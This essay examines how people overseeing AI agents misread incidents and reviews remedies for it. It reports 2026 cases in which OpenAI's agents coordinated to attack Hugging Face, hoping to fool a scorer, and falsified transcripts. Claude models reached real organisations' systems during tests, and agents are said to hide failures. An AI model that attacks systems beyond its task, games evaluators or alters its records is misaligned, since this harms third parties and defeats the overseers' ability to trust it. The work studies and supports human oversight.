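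The assumption of an outside attacker no longer held. In data/frame theory terms, OpenAI had reframed the situation, and files it had collected as evidence of an internal breach became evidence about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

Each company had part of the answer. The report doesn't say when Hugging Face first found the server's address, so it is unclear whether the companies could have made the connection on 17 July. They would have had a better chance if OpenAI had asked whether the attack could have come from its own systems, as well as whether it had harmed them.

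Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. This is a fair criticism of the days of the intrusion itself, for which the report mentions no alert. But monitoring had worked on 27 June and 5 July. Both times, people investigated and found something real, though their interpretation of it was weaker than the monitoring.

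OpenAI still did not fully understand the incident after 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they shut down another version they had missed.

### What were the agents after?

In its first public account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

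Others read the attack in a similar way. Forlini wrote in late July that the agents were looking for answers and might not have considered this cheating (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). She quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He had noticed that it used a setting that only simulates the result whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems.

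A month later, outside investigators reached a different conclusion about the motive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

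Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any ExploitGym task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this seemed to be the main motive for the attack.

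They also found that agents joined in the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. This undermines the July suggestion that the agents might not have seen anything wrong with it.

OpenAI's August account combines both explanations. It still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but adds that many agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because they were thinking about the scorer. This effort was wasted, since the scorer OpenAI used didn't check how an agent had found the flag.

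Wijk and colleagues explain the attack as a whole better, since wanting answers can't easily explain why agents kept going once they had them. The search for answers may still have mattered early on. On 8 July, for example, agents asked one another for public material about the tests that was stored on Hugging Face. There is also no reason to assume that all 700 agents had the same motive.

The agents' motive affects what a safety team should check. A team that thinks the agents wanted answers will look for leaked solutions. If the agents wanted to fool a scorer that reads their transcripts, the team has to ask whether it can trust those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case they noticed was a small, obvious test. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available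 to its scorers and monitors. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different runs.

The outside investigators had to revise their understanding too. They say both of their return visits to OpenAI substantially deepened it and led to significant revisions. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts (some of them the same) from agents that had used the message board. The first set would tend to show agents breaking into things, while the second could also show what else the agents were discussing.

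The investigators' conclusion about motive is still preliminary. Three people could not read all the text, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made mistakes they didn't catch for some time. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

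### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic had been running hacking tests too. It believed the tests had no connection to the internet, and told its Claude models so in their instructions. But a mistake in setting up test environments supplied by a partner company, Irregular, had left internet access open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says neither company knew.

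The evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts, some dating from April. But the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, as it later explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

When OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic's staff wondered whether something similar had happened in their tests. On 23 July, they began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all hacking tests. By the next day, they had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems.

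Nobody noticed anything for roughly three months, and then the search took about a day. The transcripts hadn't changed, but someone was now asking whether the tests were really sealed. This fits what Klein and his colleagues argue, that people may need a rival frame before they can look for evidence against their own.

Anthropic called its review proactive, and it was in the sense that none of the affected organisations had complained. US Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. That also seems right, because trouble at another company prompted the review.

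The review also missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI-driven search to find runs that might have had internet access, and the search missed some. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four they knew about.

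Like OpenAI, Anthropic changed its explanation. On 30 July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). Claude had been misinformed about the internet and so, Anthropic wrote, believed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both its security arrangements and the models' behaviour. In a later, fuller assessment, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

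The evidence for the first explanation was weak. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It might have written this because it was honestly mistaken or because the idea gave it a reason to carry on, and the statements do little to show which.

Anthropic looked for better evidence by rerunning the model from various points in the transcript with altered information. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, clearer signs that the systems were real should have made the model stop. These signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to judge that the outputs came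 from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

The reruns also changed how Anthropic interpreted another incident, in which an experimental Claude model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. In July the company had taken this as grounds for cautious optimism. But the model carried on in most of the reruns, so Anthropic now thinks the first outcome may have been luck.

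The original explanation is more convincing for the third model, Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A misunderstanding therefore seems to have contributed to its behaviour, though it made almost no effort to check this assumption.

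An AI company might prefer to blame a faulty set-up rather than its model, because it can fix a set-up quickly. We can't tell whether this influenced Anthropic's first account, which the company says it produced under time pressure to disclose the incidents promptly. Anthropic later published a correction that made its models look worse, whereas Cruise had left its press statement unchanged after learning that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

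### Slow recognition and slow disclosure

A company can be slow to recognise an incident, or slow to tell anyone once it has. Misframing is a natural explanation for the first delay, but the second could instead be due to legal caution, unfinished checks or a wish to avoid embarrassment. The table separates the two delays for the main incidents and one involving Australia's Medicare portal.

| Event | Recognition | Disclosure | Belief held in between |
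|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's Artifactory service, 26 June | 5 July | JFrog told of the flaw on 6 July; public account on 5 August | On-call staff judged on 27 June that the test could continue; their reasons are not recorded |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July; public told on 21 July | Probably that the test was contained and the attacker was an outsider; inferred from what staff did |
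| Claude models reach three real organisations, from April | 24 July | Organisations notified from 27 July; public told on 30 July | That the tests had no internet access; stated by Anthropic |
| Claude reaches real systems in a fourth incident, January | August | After 31 August | The same, and probably from July that the review had covered the relevant runs; the second part is inferred |
| Access to the Australian Medicare portal, reportedly in June | Reportedly August | Reportedly to the government in September | Not recorded |

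OpenAI was slow to recognise the Hugging Face attack but quick to disclose it. The earlier events are harder to classify. Some staff had known about the message board since May or June, but the public statement of 21 July didn't mention it. OpenAI first described it publicly at Black Hat on 5 August. The statement's writers may not have known about the board, or they may have left it out until they understood it better.

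In Anthropic's first three cases, almost all of the delay came before the company recognized the incidents. It took about three months to discover the earliest one and six days to publish what it had found.

The Medicare case may involve both kinds of delay. If the reported months are correct, OpenAI learned of the access one to three months after it happened. The government heard about it the following month, so that wait could have been anywhere from a few days to nearly two months. The dates don't show whether OpenAI's staff spent that time establishing the facts, thought the access was too minor to report, or knew it was serious and delayed reporting it.

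## What helps overseers notice that their frame is wrong?

In several of the 2026 incidents, the company had the decisive evidence before anyone there understood it. Some remedies prepare the operator before the agent starts work. Others slow her down while she is deciding, bring in a second person, or add a check that doesn't depend on what she believes.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Klein devised the premortem for teams that are about to carry out a plan. Team members imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down why. ShadowBox, a company that trains people in decision-making, offers it as a way to evaluate risk. Team members can easily say "no" when a manager asks whether anything could go wrong, but the premortem requires them to give reasons for a failure. The exercise also gives an operator a few rival frames to check against the evidence.

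The usual evidence for the premortem comes from experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They studied "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. They asked people to explain past or future events that were either certain or merely possible. People gave longer explanations with more specific incidents when the outcome was certain. Whether it was in the past or the future mattered much less. Klein wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. This overstates the result, because the experiments didn't measure whether the explanations were right.

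Other research on how people explain imagined successes and failures is also hard to interpret. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* describes the findings on past and future perspectives as apparently contradictory. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than some other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real flaws.

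A premortem takes an operator only a few minutes, so it may be worth doing even on this evidence. She should tell herself that the job has failed, not that it might fail. The main weakness is that people imagine the failures they already know about.

She can then write down what she would see on the screen if one of these failures were under way, and what she would do about it. Each sign should be specific, since "the agent might touch something it shouldn't" is too vague to watch for. The evidence for this habit is mostly indirect and comes from the link between violated expectations and questioning a frame.

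### Learning from experts' reasons

An operator can only write down signs of trouble that she knows, and experienced people know more of them. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) evaluates a way to pass on this knowledge without an expert present. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed the method in 2008. Trainees read an account of a realistic incident that pauses at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as which cue to watch or which goal to put first, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and write down what they missed that the experts had noticed.

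Hintze tested the method on 29 newly promoted fire officers. After a day of training, those who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for those who had worked through the same incidents without seeing those answers. He didn't account for the officers' starting scores.

Klein and Borders then tried it on about 60 Marines, using four scenarios about dealing with civilians. The Marines who saw the experts' answers agreed with the experts' first choice at 46% of decision points in their first scenario and 59% in their last. The Marines who didn't see the answers ended at 44%. In a second test, 30 soldiers used tablets, and their agreement rose from 48% to 58% in less than an hour, but the test had no comparison group, and 10 of the 30 got worse.

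These are decent results for a few hours' work. However, they measure agreement with experts, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how this translates to performance on the job. Both researchers also worked for companies connected with the method.

The choice of experts affects which frame trainees learn. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to build civilians' trust. They had a reason, since the five had plenty of combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. But the Marines therefore learned a frame that the trainers had already chosen, which is fine if the frame is good. Someone designing such training for overseers of AI agents would first have to find experts, and few people have had much feedback on whether their approvals were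 right. Incidents that have since been investigated would make the best scenarios, because the trainers would know what had really happened.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing functions are features of a procedure or a display that make people think at the moment of deciding. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether forcing functions would stop people from accepting an AI system's bad advice.

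Participants saw pictures of meals online and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations, but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some people saw the suggestion at once, sometimes with a note about the system's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. A further group had no AI help. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

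| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Over all the questions, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that it did a little harm when the AI was right, since people then found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% of the time with forcing.

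The harm would matter more if bad suggestions were rare. If an operator faced 1,000 permission prompts, 10 of them bad, and the same rates applied, forcing would lead her to get about 2 more of the bad ones right and about 50 more of the good ones wrong. The rates surely wouldn't carry over exactly, but this estimate is a reason to reserve forcing for high-stakes actions.

People also generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to an analysis of more than 100 studies described in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Buçinca and colleagues' most effective designs tended to be the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

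Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on work closer to an agent's. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI system that presented a plan as well as a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have hurt.

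Participants nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably pick the wrong one.

Asking about assumptions might help with misframing because "what am I taking for granted?" could lead an operator to write that the script stays in the sales database, which she can then check. By contrast, she can answer "what if the script used a different matching rule?" without leaving her frame. This is speculation, because the experiment concerned writing plans, not an agent's actions.

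### Letting people set the rules in advance

Another way to spare operators from deciding under pressure is to let them decide beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

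One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions and approved eight, and each participant decided the other ten. The third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each kind, they could choose to allow it, be asked each time or forbid it.

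| | Approved every action | AI model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts for overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules got the weakest protection. Their gap with the people who approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but their gap with the second group did not. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

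The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The broad categories don't fully explain why so few rules were bans. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, but none of the day's tasks required private information, and still only 10 of the 35 participants banned access to it.

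The second group's result is more worrying for anyone who hopes better alerts will fix oversight. The AI model asked participants for approval before all seven overreaching actions, and they still gave it 46% of the time, even though they knew the model would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request.

Approving an overreaching action wasn't always a mistake. Someone might be glad to have the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and 90% of those who saw that prompt approved it. But participants had said beforehand what they would want the assistant to do. In the group with rules, people later saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered, or the request may have looked reasonable when it came. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

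The experiment has some weaknesses. Nothing real was at stake, and the groups differed in several ways at once. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the random assignment had ended, although the gap was about as large among the original participants. People in the group with rules saw prompts only for actions they hadn't already allowed or banned, so we can't say that setting rules made them more willing to approve.

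An operator who writes a rule in advance should include a decision in it. With a rule like "Ask me about other databases," she would face the same prompt again, with the same frame, in the middle of a busy morning.

### A second person, and checks that come later

Someone who hasn't heard the first account of a situation has less to defend. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the open valve, and the outsiders who examined OpenAI's agents reached a different view of the agents' motive. Such cases are weak evidence, since we rarely hear about the fresh reviewers who noticed nothing. To keep a reviewer's view independent, a team would have to give her the assignment and the evidence before anyone tells her what they think happened.

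Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from an approval. An operator who wants to finish a merge by lunchtime does benefit. They also propose rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without, mainly to prevent fatigue and keep up their skills. Rotation also brings in people who haven't seen the work before, but each of them has to work out what the agent has been doing.

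Organisations can test their overseers by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in an agent's work. If an overseer misses one, she might need a break or more training. Planted errors would also supply some of the feedback that operators normally lack. Such feedback may explain why the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved.

Planted errors, like the questions in an awareness test, reflect the frame of whoever writes them. If a safety team thinks of oversight as code review, it will plant bugs, and its operators will get good at finding bugs. The team also has to remove every planted error before the work goes live.

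Monitoring how people review takes less effort. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an operator's review times fall while her approval rate stays the same, which could mean she has stopped reading. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. An operator who knows she is being timed can leave a prompt open while she answers her email.

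An audit can catch what everyone missed at the time by comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. Agents sometimes hide their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents made up files or swapped in other sources when they couldn't get the right ones. Audits usually come too late to prevent the first harm, and they depend on a log that the agent couldn't alter.

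### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues' inventory is part of their larger argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

The argument starts from the claim that developers can't test everything an agent might do, so somebody has to supervise it while it runs. The supervisor needs to stay alert, think critically and know the work. But the longer people use AI systems, the less they practise these skills, so the skills decline and people become quicker to approve. If a company then treats their approvals as a sign that the agent did well and trains the next version on them, it will produce agents that are good at getting approval. Those agents will write confident summaries and plans that are easy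 to skim, which will make oversight harder still.

The first half of this applies Bainbridge's irony to agents and is believable, but the evidence for a lasting decline is thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on studies of students, initial findings about brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints from people who supervise agents. Most of this evidence is about using AI rather than overseeing it. It also doesn't distinguish operators who are tired and will recover after a night's sleep from those who have lost a skill.

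They present the training loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it, but Yan's results show how it could start. Participants approved about half of the overreaching actions they saw. A company that counted those approvals as successes would train its agent to overreach.

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies by goal and by who should implement them, but sorting them by where the evidence comes from is also useful.

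| Proposal | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Approval before consequential actions | Tested on a simulated agent by Yan; people blocked 60% of overreaching actions |
| Rules about what the agent may do alone | Tested on a simulated agent by Yan; people blocked 40% |
| Planted errors | Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in a coding agent's work, but to study people and not to test the remedy |
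| Questions about assumptions | Carried over from AI-assisted writing, where Ghosh and colleagues found less overreliance |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Carried over from choosing ingredients, where Buçinca and colleagues found fewer errors when the AI was wrong |
| Tracking how often people overrule the system | Carried over from research on doctors who receive too many alerts |
| Breaks and rotation | Carried over from research on fatigue and automation |
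| Tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal |

The two remedies that researchers have tested directly may not be the best ones. Mitchell and colleagues rightly point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. A question about assumptions helps only if she pays attention to it, and she may soon be answering it by reflex.

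### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The point about speed is stronger, because a new model can make an operator's old cues useless. People can probably adapt if somebody tells them what they have missed, but people who supervise agents seldom get this feedback, so it would be unwise to count on them to adapt on their own.

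Others think better tools will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people don't read explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. They add that no display can fix a job that leaves people exhausted.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) give some support to this reply in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, even though they favour regulating what agents show their users. They examined 22 systems and warn that too much detail about an agent's actions can overwhelm people, and that making someone watch doesn't guarantee that she pays attention. They also found that many systems tell users that an agent is working in a sandbox but not whether the sandbox is still intact. A sandbox label could strengthen a false frame, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff already believed that their tests were sealed.

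The reply is convincing about tools that give people more to read, but less so about tools that limit what an agent can do, since such limits work even when the operator is tired.

The last objection is that developers will solve alignment, after which agents won't need close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that a perfect agent is unrealistic because different users want different things. They add that developers often train models on people's ratings, which are a poor guide if the raters aren't paying attention. Their answer seems right for now, given what agents did in the summer of 2026. Still, the objection doesn't require perfect agents. If agents overreached much less often, operators would have less to catch, although they would also be even less likely to expect overreach when it happened.

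### Two remedies for the customer records

Suppose the operator in the customer-records example does a premortem before she assigns the agent the task. She imagines that it is next month and the merge has been a disaster. The first causes she thinks of are that the script merged records of different people and that nobody had made a backup. If she stops there, she will go straight to the matching rule and again overlook the billing login.

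She can reduce this risk by imagining one more failure, in which every merge was correct and the company was still in trouble. This makes her think about things other than merging, such as whether the agent might have emailed customers or changed records somewhere else. She writes, "This job changes the sales database only. If the script connects to anything else, I reject it." When the prompt for `merge_customers.py` appears, she spends a minute or two searching the file for connections and finds the second login, which she has already decided is a reason to reject the script.

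She might not think of other systems at all, so the retailer could add a second remedy. Before the script runs on live data, she tests it on a copy of the sales database, on a machine that can't reach the company's other systems. She then gives a colleague her original instruction and the raw log, without the agent's summary or her own opinion, and asks him to list every system the script used or tried to use.

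The log shows a failed attempt to connect to the billing system. The operator might have explained this away by reasoning that `billing_accounts` belongs with the sales records. Her colleague hasn't heard that explanation and can see that the instruction doesn't mention billing, so he is likely to ask about the attempt. His review helps only if the log records failed connections and he reads it properly. It would also take perhaps half an hour of two people's time, which is reasonable for 40,000 live customer records but not for every command.
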